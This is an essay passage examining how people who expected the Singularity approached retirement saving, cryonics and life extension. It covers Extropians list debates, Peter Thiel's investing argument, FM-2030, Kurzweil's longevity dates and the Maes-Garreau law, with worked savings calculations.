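On 24 April, Yudkowsky answered with arithmetic. He said it did not matter to an altruist whether the Singularity was 95% likely or 5% likely. It mattered whether one person's efforts could raise the chance to 95.001% or 5.001%. The increase is the same in both cases, 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If a good Singularity saves all six billion people then alive, the expected gain is

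6,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 60,000 lives.

He also estimated that reaching the Singularity a day sooner would save about 150,000 lives, the same figure Bradbury had used. At that rate, reaching it ten hours sooner would save slightly more people than raising its probability by 0.001 percentage points.

The 60,000 depends entirely on the 0.001, which Yudkowsky gave without deriving it. He did not argue that Fabulich's savings, or anyone's, could shift the odds that far. The calculation also assumes that a Singularity would save everyone and that everyone would otherwise be lost, although many of the six billion would have lived long and reasonable lives anyway.

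#### Fabulich's objection

Two days later, Fabulich wrote that he had lost much of his confidence in the bet. He doubted that devoting his life to the Singularity or to life extension would have any effect, "even to the millionth of a percentage point", and he was unsure whether any effect would be good. He added that almost nobody outside the movement agreed that such work was the best way to help oneself or others, and asked what made it so much better than raising a family and retiring peacefully.

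On Yudkowsky's assumptions, improving the odds by a millionth of a percentage point is still worth 60 lives. A person who values everyone equally might accept a hard life for that, so the small size of the effect doesn't defeat the argument. Doubt about whether the work would help or harm is more damaging. If Fabulich's work has a probability *q* of improving the odds and 1 − *q* of worsening them by the same amount, the expected benefit is 2*q* − 1 times what it would be if he were certain to help. At 51% confidence that he would help, the expected gain falls from 60,000 lives to 1,200, and at 49% it becomes an expected loss of 1,200 lives.

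If both doubts apply, with an effect of a millionth of a percentage point and 51% confidence in its direction, the expected gain is 1.2 lives. Someone who wants to save lives might do better by giving a little money to a good hospital.

Yudkowsky could reply that six billion is far too low, because he also counted the vast number of people who might live later if humanity survived. Including them multiplies the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same factor, so a person who doesn't know whether their work helps or hurts still doesn't know whether to do it. By 2008, Yudkowsky himself believed that his 1999 plan would have made the outcome worse.

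On 3 May, Yudkowsky conceded that Fabulich's effect might not be positive, calling this "absolutely, totally, completely true", but pointed out that doing nothing can also have unintended consequences. He was unmoved by how few people agreed with him, because he considered popular opinion weak evidence compared with the arguments themselves. He also asked how Fabulich would feel after the Singularity if he had seen it coming and not tried to help.

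His main answer was that people living before the Singularity have an "insane amount of leverage" over everyone who comes after it. He gave the example of a janitor in Peoria, Illinois. He thought the janitor's incidental effect on the Singularity, good or bad, would probably matter orders of magnitude more than the direct value of raising a mortal family.

This comparison is unfair to the family because Yudkowsky counted the indirect effects of the janitor's life but only the direct effects of the parent's. If a janitor's incidental effects are so large, a parent's must be large too, since children grow up to vote, invent things and influence other people. The example also shows why it would be valuable to get good information before acting instead of hurrying, since an enormous effect may be good or bad.

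He drew a much more moderate practical rule from it, that people should give to the Singularity whatever share of their resources they already gave to altruism and the long-term future. Someone who donated 5% of a salary could redirect that 5% and still pay into a pension from the rest. If the Singularity never came, the loss would fall mainly on other causes the money might have supported. This answered Fabulich better than the arithmetic did, but it did not tell him how large the share should be. Linksvayer had come closest to answering that question, and nobody quoted here gave Fabulich a specific reason to think an ordinary salary could make the difference.

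### Marriage and the Second Coming

In the same message as the arithmetic, Yudkowsky mentioned an argument he sometimes used to make people look at things differently. He wrote that not marrying for 10 to 20 years isn't much of a sacrifice for someone who expects those years to be an infinitesimal fraction of their life. Twenty years is a quarter of an 80-year life but only one five-hundredth of a 10,000-year life. The argument is sound if the person does live that long. If not, someone who waits from 22 to 42 has given up marriage for a large part of adult life and may have lost the chance to have children.

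Yudkowsky immediately added, "But that really has nothing to do with it." He imagined an infallible prophet telling him that he would create a Friendly AI, see it take off and then die under a truck thirty minutes before he could benefit. He hoped he would still live in exactly the same way. So he did not justify his choices by the extra years he expected, and quoting the remark about marriage as his reason misrepresents him.

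He did say that his work required sacrifices. He avoided some kinds of fun because they were too risky or took too much time for the energy they restored. He mentioned that he might not have a girlfriend, but said that people who did not "pass on that part of life" might be missing the chance to build an AI or to know that their lives were significant. He thought he probably added less happiness to the world around him than he could have, but accepted this because he considered it "a good bet". He also accepted that he might try to prevent a disaster and fail, and wrote that he would regret the failure but not the attempt.

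Dave Sill wrote that Yudkowsky would sound like a Christian zealot if he replaced "Singularity" with "Second Coming". Sill thought all motivation was ultimately selfish, and that most people were happy with the way things were and did not want anyone to sacrifice a life to save them. He was also uneasy about an AI whose creator had been too absorbed in the work to experience "the joys of life", and he preferred slower progress that drew on a broader range of experience.

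Yudkowsky replied that free countries exist because people were willing to die for them, and that dedication isn't wrong just because some causes are bad. This is a good answer to the charge of zealotry. The comparison to the Second Coming can describe how a person holds a belief, but it can't show whether the belief is true. Still, Sill had a point about the people affected, who would all have had to live with Yudkowsky's superintelligence whether they wanted it or not. Yudkowsky doubted that 90% of them would want him to stay out of it, but said that even then the remaining 10% would be "clientele enough".

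Others denied that Yudkowsky was making a sacrifice. The writer Damien Broderick argued that people find satisfaction in work they consider meaningful while they are doing it, even if it is later destroyed. Yudkowsky answered that satisfaction helps people do the work, but the purpose of philanthropy is to help as many people as possible. Atkins (2002) could not imagine anything else that would make Yudkowsky happier. She also warned that people alive now "cannot be totally mortgaged off" for those who might live later, since earlier attempts had ended in disaster.

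In her reply to Fabulich, Atkins called work for the Singularity "pure joy" and rejected his idea that it meant putting off satisfaction. The bet is much easier to defend for someone who feels this way, because they lose little if the forecast fails. That describes Yudkowsky better than Fabulich. Yudkowsky would spend his days on a problem that fascinated him. Fabulich was considering a better-paid but less enjoyable job to fund work he did not want to do himself, so his satisfaction would have to come mostly from the results of that work.

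Fabulich had ended his posts with lines from the poet E. E. Cummings: "unless you love someone / nothing else makes any sense".

### The computer games

Fabulich did not announce a decision in these messages. According to *Dan Fabulich*, an entry in the interactive fiction wiki IFWiki, a man of that name co-founded the company Choice of Games in 2009 and wrote *Choice of the Dragon* and *Choice of Broadsides*, both released in 2010. On a public profile, dfabulich calls himself Dan and describes the company's products as text-based interactive novels. Choice of Games was still publishing announcements under his full name in April 2025.

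The name is unusual, so this is probably the person who wrote to the list in 2002, but that is not proof. If so, he took up one of the two occupations he had imagined for a future in which his own contribution hardly mattered. His reasons are unknown, and so is whether he saved for retirement or gave money to immortality research. A games company can support its founder whether or not anyone cures ageing. The only date he mentioned for his own survival, 2067, is still four decades away.

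## Going without retirement savings, 2007 to 2011

In 2002, Dan Fabulich asked the Extropians list how much to save if he might live for centuries. Between 2007 and 2011, other people who took the Singularity seriously asked whether to save for old age at all. A few were apparently saving nothing, or less than before, but none gave a dollar amount, so any estimate of the cost has to rely on hypothetical examples.

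In notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He also stood by his forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which was the best-known prediction.

### Peterson's answer

In the February 2007 post *What world are you going to retire into?*, a blogger recalled being at a conference with a boyfriend and asking Christine Peterson, the head of the Foresight Institute, whether they should be saving for retirement. According to the blogger, Peterson looked at them as if they were insane and said, "Of course not!"

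The rest of her answer was more cautious. She agreed that money was useful for the time being and that the couple should save some, but thought they would do better to spend their resources on improving themselves. The blogger explained that if nanotechnology ended scarcity, people would still value intelligence, knowledge, skill and creativity, so a good reputation would be worth more than a large balance at an investment company.

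This is a second-hand account of a short conversation. The blogger did not say when it took place or whether the couple took Peterson's advice. She may have been exaggerating for effect, and her answer does not show how she managed her own money.

The post drew one comment, from a reader in a first full-time job who had read Kurzweil and wondered whether to start saving for retirement. The reader concluded "'guess not", but ended the comment half-seriously considering saving after all, in the hope that the government would compensate people who had paid into a pension but never grew old enough to collect it. Elon Musk has since gone further than Peterson and called retirement saving irrelevant (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026).

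Peterson's advice was less reckless than it sounds, because skills keep their value even if nanotechnology never arrives. But it only works if people spend the money on improving themselves.

### The man who cut his contributions

LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, had a monthly thread for quotations. In October 2010, someone posted a comment there that "tocomment" had written on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The replies in *Rationality quotes* (2010) treated him as going without a normal retirement plan because he expected the Singularity to come first. They do not give his age or income, and what happened to him afterwards is unknown.

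One user thought this sounded like a bad idea. Another agreed that it sounded bad, but mostly because it offended common sense, as cryonics does. The second user suspected that tocomment had misjudged the future and had not allowed for errors in his own reasoning, but thought he was right to act on what he believed. The user added that people would call him unwise whether or not they shared his beliefs.

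The same user argued that ordinary savers are also relying on a single assumption, that the economy and the law will stay much as they are for decades. The user added that useful skills and good social connections have protected old people in every culture, yet nobody looks down on a person who neglects them to pay into a pension. There is some truth in this, but people can do both. Someone who pays into a pension every month still has plenty of time to make friends, and an old person who needs nursing care will usually need money as well.

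A third participant said he thought a singularity and a major economic upheaval were each much more likely in the next 30 years than the "business as usual" for which retirement accounts were designed. He also expected dollars to be worth much less to him by age 60. Yet he was still contributing to his retirement accounts, and he had only about 8% of his savings in anything suited to the futures he considered likely.

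He had stopped paying the maximum into his 401(k), which for him had been 25% of his pre-tax earnings, and he was keeping a car loan he could have paid off. He described this as having "gotten a bit better". Another user enjoyed the irony, since in almost every other discussion of personal finance those changes count as getting worse.

The car loan is a very small version of the 125% mortgage that Curt Adams imagined in 2001, but it lasts only a few years, so a borrower who can afford the payments risks little more than the interest.

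He admitted that if he were really serious, he would empty most of the retirement account, despite the large penalty, and put the money into something else. When someone asked what that would be, he did not say. The question is hard to answer because a person who expects money to become useless has no obvious reason to prefer one investment to another, and may want to spend it instead.

### The Singularity Institute's employees

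Joshua Fox worked at IBM and was a research associate of the Singularity Institute. In his November 2011 essay *Planning for the End of the Era*, he wrote that the institute's employees "have no retirement savings plan" and instead invested their time in making a good Singularity more likely (Fox, 2011). He added that they were acting on their stated beliefs.

In American usage, "retirement savings plan" often means an employer benefit such as a 401(k). If Fox meant this, he was describing the institute's benefits. Many small non-profits offer no such plan because it costs money and takes work to run. Employees could still have opened their own accounts. His remark about putting money where one's mouth is suggests that he meant a personal choice, though perhaps both were true. He named nobody and gave no figures.

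He probably knew the facts because of his connection to the institute, but that connection also gave him a reason to present them as a sign of commitment. The sentence is therefore fair evidence that the institute had no pension scheme in 2011, and much weaker evidence that any particular employee chose not to save because of a forecast.

### What ten missed years cost

Suppose that a woman aged 30 decides in 2001 that the Singularity will make her savings pointless. She would otherwise have put away $5,000 at the end of each year. She changes her mind after ten years and saves normally from 2011 until the end of 2036, when she is 65. If her investments would have earned 5% a year after inflation, the ten missed payments would have grown by the end of 2010 to

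$5,000 × (1.05¹⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $62,900.

That sum would then have had 26 more years to grow:

$62,900 × 1.05²⁶ ≈ $224,000.

She put off saving $50,000 and, assuming a 5% return, will reach 65 with $224,000 less after adjusting for inflation. By the end of 2026, the gap is already about $137,000. The shortfall at 65 would be about $124,000 with a 3% return and $401,000 with a 7% return. If her employer would have added 50 cents to every dollar she saved, the shortfall at 5% would be about $335,000.

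She can make up the difference, but the extra amount she must save each year rises quickly the longer she waits. If she starts in 2011, she would need to save about $4,400 a year on top of her normal contributions. If she starts in 2021, she would need about $9,500 a year, and if she starts in 2027, about $17,800.

The $224,000 overstates her loss in one respect, because she had an extra $50,000 to spend in her thirties and presumably enjoyed it. If she spent it on training, as Peterson advised, she comes out ahead financially as long as the training raises her after-tax income by more than $4,400 a year from 2011 onwards and she saves the increase. A good qualification could easily do that, though a course she took only out of interest probably would not.

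This assumes that she will need the money in 2036. If the Singularity arrives in 2030, she will have lost nothing by skipping the payments if it makes everyone rich, and she will have had the $50,000 to spend before then if it kills everyone.

### Why the same belief led to opposite advice

Fox's larger complaint was that transhumanists gave contradictory savings advice. They believed they knew something important about the future that most investors did not, so they should have been able to profit from it. Instead, some said planning for the Singularity was essential to investing well, and others said the Singularity made retirement savings pointless. Fox wrote that knowledge that leads to contradictory conclusions is "worse than useless".

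He traced the disagreement to three meanings of "Singularity" that Yudkowsky had distinguished. Some people meant that technology was improving at an accelerating rate. Others meant a point beyond which nobody could predict anything. Still others meant I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

#### Invest more

Kurzweil, the main advocate of accelerating change, argued that most people underestimate future growth because they expect progress to continue at its present speed. If he was right, investors should buy shares before everyone else noticed. Fox suggested funds that track the whole market, with extra money in technology companies. He also said that as computers replaced workers, labour would lose value and the owners of the machines would gain.

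Even someone who expects enormous change has a good reason to save, because a worker whose only asset is the ability to work could do badly in a very rich economy. The case for trying to beat the market is weaker, because that requires other investors to be wrong and to realise their mistake before the saver needs the money.

Longer lives could also be a reason to save more, since a healthy person might spend a century or more in retirement and would have to live mainly on interest. Fox recommended buying an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life, before insurers realized how much longer people would live. But a company that had promised lifelong incomes to people who then lived for centuries would probably go bankrupt.

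#### Save nothing

The same forecast of accelerating growth can also be a reason not to save. Fox asked why anyone should struggle to become a trillionaire among billionaires if everyone is going to be extremely rich. He cited the economist James Miller, who expected people to spend freely instead of saving as the Singularity approached, which would raise interest rates.

Miller's point limits how far sensible people should follow others in giving up saving. If many savers stop lending, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to those who continue, so anyone who doubts the Singularity earns more by saving. Interest rates were very low in 2011. The financial crisis was a major reason, but there was no sign that the public had stopped saving because they expected superintelligence.

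Kurzweil himself did not treat abundance as a reason to ignore money, and one of his ventures was a hedge fund called FatKat.

People who thought the future was completely unpredictable had a simpler reason to save nothing. Words such as "savings" and "retirement" might have no meaning in a world that nobody today could understand. But if nothing about that world is predictable, nobody can predict that money will be useless there.

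#### Give to AI research

People who expected an intelligence explosion agreed that pensions would not matter, because a superintelligence would either look after people or do them severe harm. But they thought the designers of the first seed AI could influence which happened, so the money they would have put into a pension might do a great deal of good in a laboratory, and so might their time.

Fox also considered whether a purely selfish person should donate. He decided it could make sense if the Singularity would bring either extreme happiness or total destruction, if a small team had a good chance of tipping the result, and if ordinary investments would probably lose their meaning. He called this combination "a very long shot". Even if all of it were true, a selfish person might prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

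His argument also leaves out the size of the gift. A team of scientists may have a good chance of changing the result even if one more donation of $5,000 changes almost nothing, as Mike Linksvayer had told Fabulich in 2002. Yudkowsky answered Fabulich that a tiny effect is enough, but that works only for altruists. A selfish donor has only one life to save, so a tiny effect is hardly worth $5,000.

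Fox recommended dividing the money among ordinary investments, a range of advanced technology companies and long-term research intended to improve humanity's chances. He noted that ordinary investments were also the safer choice "if all this transhumanism stuff is poppycock". He did not say how large each share should be.

Fox was too hard on his fellow transhumanists when he called their knowledge useless. They agreed that something huge was coming, but a saver needs to know who will own what after the Singularity, and can't work that out from its date. Two people who both expect it in 2030 can have good reasons to treat their pensions differently.

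### Thiel's bet on a boom

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who was then running the hedge fund Clarium Capital, spoke about investing at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a press report, recorded him telling the audience that the Singularity would either succeed and produce "the biggest boom ever" or probably "blow up the whole world". According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he concluded that the only real choice was to bet on success, since people who predict the end of the world do not make much money even if they are right.

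To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a share will be worth $100 after a boom and nothing if the world ends, and the chance of the world ending is 40%. Cash would also be worthless if the world ended, so the investor's choice matters only if the boom comes, when the share is worth $100. Ignoring interest, a selfish investor should therefore buy at any price below $100, even though the share is worth only $60 on average, and the same is true however likely the catastrophe is.

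Thiel made a similar argument about globalization. In an essay quoted in the blog post *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, he wrote that investors had to bet on it because no investment would be good in a century in which it failed. If enough investors think like this, share prices will be high even when the danger is great, so a rising market is poor evidence that the world is safe.

The argument fails if there is a good chance of an outcome in between. Suppose the chance of a boom is 30%, the chance of a catastrophe is still 40%, and there is a 30% chance that life goes on much as before and the share is worth $30. In the futures where money still matters, the boom and the ordinary outcome are equally likely, so the share is worth $65 on average. An investor who ignored the ordinary outcome and paid $90 would have overpaid. As far as the Singularity is concerned, most years since 2007 have been ordinary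 in this sense.

In other disasters, money matters more than usual. A few months after Thiel spoke, the American economy entered a severe recession. Someone who lost a job in 2008 needed savings badly and might have had to sell shares when they were cheap.

In his account of the 2007 talk, Fox gives Thiel more credit for thinking about disasters. He reports that Thiel recommended investments that would do well in both very good and very bad times, such as insurance companies. The reasoning was that insurers make large profits when little goes wrong, and the government has to rescue them if too much does. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the United States government did rescue the insurer AIG, but it took nearly 80% of the company in return, and existing shareholders lost most of their money.

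In *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition*, Khan (2010) quoted a *Wired* interviewer who told Thiel that the stock market had rallied strongly and Clarium had "bet the wrong way". Neither the interviewer nor Khan connected those bets with the Singularity, so Clarium's results don't help in judging the argument. Khan also remembered Thiel doubting, at the 2009 summit, that another bubble was coming, and was surprised that he told *Wired* a few months later that the market was already in one.

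Other professional investors seem to have changed very little because of the Singularity. The New Atlantis reported on an investors' panel at one of the later summits, where a panellist said in effect that he and his colleagues kept the Singularity in mind but that it had no real influence on their investing. He did not look more than about ten years ahead. Thiel thought it did have some influence, and said it was a good time to buy into biotechnology. If professional technology investors could hardly use the forecast, ordinary savers had little chance of doing better.

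### How much to save if savings may be useless

Thiel's argument is about what to buy with savings. A simple model can help with how much to save. Suppose a person earns income in one period and lives on savings in a second period of the same length. If they save a share *s* of their income and earn no interest, they spend 1 − *s* of it while working and *s* in retirement.

Economists often model the satisfaction people get from spending as the logarithm of the amount they spend. Each doubling of spending then adds the same satisfaction, so an extra $1,000 matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

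Let *p* be the probability that the savings turn out to be useless, because the person is dead or because everyone is rich anyway. In that case it makes no difference how much the person saved, so only the remaining probability, 1 − *p*, counts. The person should choose *s* to make the following as large as possible:

ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*s*).

Saving slightly more reduces satisfaction now at the rate 1/(1 − *s*) and increases expected satisfaction later at the rate (1 − *p*)/*s*. At the best choice, these are equal:

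1/(1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*)/*s*

*s* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

*s* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

In this model, a person who is sure of needing the money saves half of it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the money will be useless saves a third, and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance saves 9%. Only a person who is certain that it will be useless should save nothing, because having nothing to live on counts as infinitely bad.

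Most people in rich countries can expect at least a small state pension, which considerably lowers the best savings rate. If the pension is a share *b* of working income, that rate becomes (1 − *p* − *b*)/(2 − *p*), or zero if that is negative.

| Chance that savings are useless | Best share to save, no pension | Best share to save, pension worth 20% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
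| 80% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% | 0% |

Saving nothing for retirement is reasonable only for someone who is very confident, though not necessarily certain, that the Singularity will come, and who is willing to live on the state pension if it doesn't.

These percentages are too high for most people, who spend more years working than retired. If retirement lasts half as long as working life and there is no state pension, the share of income to save falls to 33%, 20% and 5% for Singularity probabilities of 0%, 50% and 90%. Moderate confidence in the Singularity therefore justifies saving somewhat less, and only very high confidence justifies stopping, though this pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

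The probability *p* is also smaller than the chance of a Singularity, because money might still matter afterwards. To put numbers on Fox's puzzle, suppose two people both give a 70% chance that the Singularity will come before they retire. One thinks it would make savings useless nine times out of ten, so *p* is 63% and the best share to save is 27%. The other thinks it would do so only one time in ten, so *p* is 7% and the best share is 48%.

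If satisfaction is logarithmic, leaving out interest does not change the best share to save. A higher return makes each saved dollar more productive, but it also means that the person needs to save fewer dollars. These effects cancel exactly, even for a thousandfold return. The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* mentions the view that people should now save more because AI stocks could soar. People who recommend this therefore need a further reason, such as wanting money to give away or expecting to lose their jobs to machines.

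Other omissions could change the answer substantially. The model leaves out illness, unemployment and children, all of which people need savings for long before they retire. It also omits taxes and employers' contributions, which usually favour saving, and ordinary early death, which favours saving less. Most importantly, the person in the model chooses only once. Real savers can reconsider every few years and save more if the Singularity seems further off, although each year of delay makes catching up more expensive.

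The LessWrong user who cut his 401(k) payments thought he was being inconsistent because he had not emptied the account. By this model, he was too hard on himself. He considered two kinds of upheaval each much more likely than business as usual. If he gave business as usual, say, a 20% chance and expected his savings to be useless otherwise, he should still have saved a third as much as someone with no such expectations, assuming no state pension. He didn't say how much he was still paying in.

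## Trying to stay alive until the predicted date

Some people who expected the Singularity to bring a cure for ageing tried to stay healthy until the predicted date, and some arranged cryonics in case they died first. If the cure were to arrive in 2030, a person who died in 2029 might lose centuries of life instead of a few years of old age. The same forecast could make a pension look pointless, but trying to stay healthy was usually safer than giving up saving, because exercise helps people whether or not the Singularity comes.

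### The man who named himself after 2030

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian novelist who became a futurist in the United States, changed his name to FM-2030. He was born in Brussels on 15 October 1930 and would have turned 100 in 2030. According to Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever*, which draws on his notebooks, he settled on the name in about 1985 and filed the paperwork in 1988. An obituary reposted by Sarno (2000), in *[OT] Futurist FM-2030 is stored in liquid nitrogen after death at 69*, dates the legal change to the mid-1970s. The later date is more likely, since the Los Angeles Times' *Are You Ready?* (1989) described the change as recent.

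FM-2030 wrote in the margin of a notepad that "2030 will be a magical time". But he had also considered the names FM 2020, FM 2050 and FM 2121, so he probably did not start from a precise forecast. He also changed his name because he believed in neither families nor nations and saw no point in a name that came from them.

In Miami New Times' *His Name Is FM-2030*, FM-2030 said that people who were still around in 2030 had "a very good chance" of being around indefinitely. In a 1980s lecture on longevity, he had called it "an absolute guarantee" that anyone alive fifty years later would live forever.

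Both statements apply only to people who reach the date. At ordinary death rates, a man of 55 in 1985 had about a one in a hundred chance of living to 100, so FM-2030 was unlikely to reach 2030 unless medicine improved greatly well before then. In the meantime, he recommended a proper diet, exercise and avoiding stress, which was good advice regardless of the forecast.

FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer in New York on 8 July 2000, aged 69. He had been revising a book called *Countdown to Immortality*. His death shows how little control a healthy person has over whether they live another thirty years. It does not show that his forecast was wrong, because 2030 has not arrived.

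### Cryonics as a second chance

FM-2030 had arranged for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona to preserve him at very low temperature. He had also spent years urging his friends to do the same, but almost none of his followers ever did. In Cryonics (2000), Alcor's president, Fred Chamberlain, described a 1997 gathering where the friends asked for a lower price and firmer guarantees. FM-2030 reminded them that they had been hearing the case for cryonics for thirty years and were "still not signed up."

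His own preservation went badly at first. He had discussed having a team stand by as he was dying, but nobody arranged it, and no Alcor member was present when he died. He received none of the usual initial medications, cooling started late, and thirty hours passed before surgery began in Arizona. In an earlier case that year, Alcor's advisers had said that such a delay would make it "futile" to try to protect the brain from ice.

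The surgeons tried anyway, using a new method that reached the brain's blood vessels directly. Over about four hours, they replaced water in the brain with glycerol, which limits ice crystal formation, and reached the concentration they wanted. Chamberlain was delighted but admitted that nobody knew how much damage the delay had done.

Bidoun reports that FM-2030's body was "promptly vitrified". Vitrification uses enough antifreeze to turn tissue into a kind of glass without ice crystals. Chamberlain announced in the same issue of the magazine that Alcor would now use it for patients having only their heads preserved, but he wrote that the fluids had not quite been ready in time for FM-2030. If Chamberlain was right, Bidoun is wrong that Alcor vitrified FM-2030 and that it acted promptly.

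Alcor itself says that freezing with glycerol still causes serious damage that no existing technology can repair. Chamberlain thought repair would need advanced nanotechnology and might still produce anything from full recovery to an "amnesiac clone". Cryonics patients don't need the technology to arrive by the date in a forecast like FM-2030's, but they still need it to arrive eventually. In 1995, Drexler predicted the first revivals for 2026, which is almost over without one.

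On the Extropians list, Robert Bradbury recommended cryonics for much the same reason. In April 2002, in the discussion of Dan Fabulich's savings, he called a cryonics plan "the best bet" for anyone who wanted to benefit personally from research into ageing. He wrote that it was the only solution then available for deaths like that of Fabulich's father. He did not say in that message whether he had signed up.

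Bradbury was more hopeful about medicine than this advice suggests. He described a forthcoming paper on a system of tiny robots that would eliminate about 80% of the current causes of death, including cancer and heart disease. He also expected life-extending drugs to reach ordinary people about twenty years after their invention, once their patents expired. He challenged sceptics to explain why the anaemia drug EPO wouldn't be as cheap as aspirin by then. Competing versions of EPO appeared within twenty years, but they still cost far more than aspirin, and nobody has built the robots.

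Alcor charges about $80,000 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body, according to Farsight's *The Zombie Futurist*. Bloomberg Businessweek's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death* (2023) reports that Alcor had more than 200 bodies or heads in storage and about 1,500 members who planned to be preserved.

Whether this price is reasonable depends on the chance of revival, which nobody can measure. Suppose revival requires that Alcor reach the patient quickly, that the brain keep the information that makes up the person, that Alcor survive long enough, and that someone develop the technology and use it. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, the chance of revival is about 6%, and the $80,000 option costs about $1.3 million per expected revival. If each has a 10% chance, the cost per expected revival is $800 million. A person can firmly believe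 in future nanotechnology and still decide that the money would do more for their family.

### Kurzweil's bridges

Ray Kurzweil has the most detailed plan for living until the Singularity. *Fantastic Voyage*, his 2004 book with the physician Terry Grossman, describes three "bridges". The first is present-day medicine, including diet, exercise, supplements and regular tests. It only has to keep a person alive until the second, biotechnology that can correct disease and ageing. The second has to keep them alive until the third, nanotechnology that can repair and rebuild the body.

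In 2002, Fabulich similarly argued that reaching 200 would make a person more likely to reach 400, because researchers would have had another two centuries to improve the technology.

Kurzweil also had a medical reason to look after himself. He has written that doctors diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes at 35 and that he devised his own diet and exercise programme in response. By 2005, he was taking about 250 pills a day and having several intravenous treatments a week. In a 2024 interview, he said he was taking about 80 pills a day and called cryonics his fallback. He may have cut the number of pills by more than the doses.

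Trials give little reason to copy Kurzweil. A 2012 Cochrane review combined 78 randomised trials of antioxidant supplements, with almost 297,000 participants, and found no reduction in deaths. Beta-carotene and vitamin E seemed to increase deaths slightly. The trials did not test Kurzweil's own combination, which he adjusts using blood tests, so they can't show that it fails. But his being alive at 78 is hardly evidence that it works, since most American men who were his age in 2005 are alive too.

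#### His dates

Kurzweil has kept his two best-known forecasts, and neither date has passed yet. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He also predicts that by 2045 people will have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, which he calls the Singularity.

In 2026, he added a date that matters more for his own survival. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports that he expects "longevity escape velocity" in about 2032, after which medicine would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passed. People could still die in accidents or from infections.

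At ordinary American death rates, a man of 78 has roughly a two in three chance of living another six years, to 2032, but only about a one in twenty chance of living until 2045. A healthy, wealthy man like Kurzweil should do better, but his hopes of seeing the Singularity still depend heavily on the life-extension methods he calls "bridges".

Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?* gives his estimate that medical progress now adds about five months to life expectancy for each year a person lives. At that rate, people still lose seven months of remaining life expectancy a year. If the gain rises steadily to twelve months by 2032, they will lose 21 months in total before the losses stop. If it stays at five months, they will lose 42 months by 2032 and keep losing more.

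A gain of five months a year is already optimistic. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months a year for much of the twentieth century, and the gains have since slowed. Much of the earlier progress came from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and saving infants, according to Ynetnews. Extending the lives of old people with several chronic diseases is much harder.

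Kurzweil expects AI to overcome this by testing millions of possible treatments. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he predicts trials on "simulated humans" by 2030, which would let researchers test them all by 2032. But researchers would first have to check that the simulations predict what happens to real people. It also takes years to see whether a treatment makes people live longer, so no one could show by 2032 that a drug discovered in 2030 adds decades to life.

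Kurzweil's record on other subjects is of limited help in judging his medical predictions. In 2010 he rated his own predictions as 86% accurate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports volunteers' assessments of the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It found his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate. The successes that Business Today mentions are all in computing (the internet, smartphones and AI), and someone who predicts computing well may not predict medicine well.

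### Do forecasters choose dates they can live to see?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" that people who hope to live forever predict immortality just in time for themselves. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every person. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this.

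The writer Kevin Kelly stated the idea as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007). He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope among people predicting other technologies. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can come true in the predictor's lifetime. The law is that most favourable predictions about technology will fall before that date.

Kelly and a researcher collected all the Singularity predictions they could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. In half the cases, the predicted date fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming a generous lifespan of 100 years. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions.

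A reader later complained that the list was poorly referenced. The list's earliest dates included 2001 for Nick Hogard, 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky, though 2005 was not Yudkowsky's central estimate.

Four of the people discussed so far show how much depends on the exact claim:

| Forecaster | Born | Date | Age reached that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-2030 | 1930 | 2030 | 100 |
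| Vinge | 1944 | 2005 to 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2032 for escape velocity, 2045 for the Singularity | 84 and 97 |
| Yudkowsky, in 2002 | 1979 | More likely 2008 to 2015 | 29 to 36 |

All four dates fall within a 100-year life, so they fit Kelly's law. But only Vinge's range includes the year he turned 70, and Yudkowsky expected the Singularity decades before he was likely to die of old age. Assuming a 100-year life is also unrealistic. FM-2030 died at 69, and Vinge died in 2024 at 79, six years before his range ended.

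Armstrong and colleagues used a larger sample, a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave timelines. They found no evidence that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of who made them.

That habit could produce much of the pattern Kelly found. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will usually expect to live to see it, even with no hope of immortality. If people chose their dates out of fear of death, a 30-year-old should tend to predict a later date than a 60-year-old.

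The test covered predictions of human-level AI in general, whereas Maes had studied people who predicted that they could copy their minds into machines. Those people had more to gain personally from an early date, so they could still be biased in a way that does not show up in the larger group. But a forecaster's birth date alone is not enough evidence that their prediction was biased.

### What happens if the date is missed

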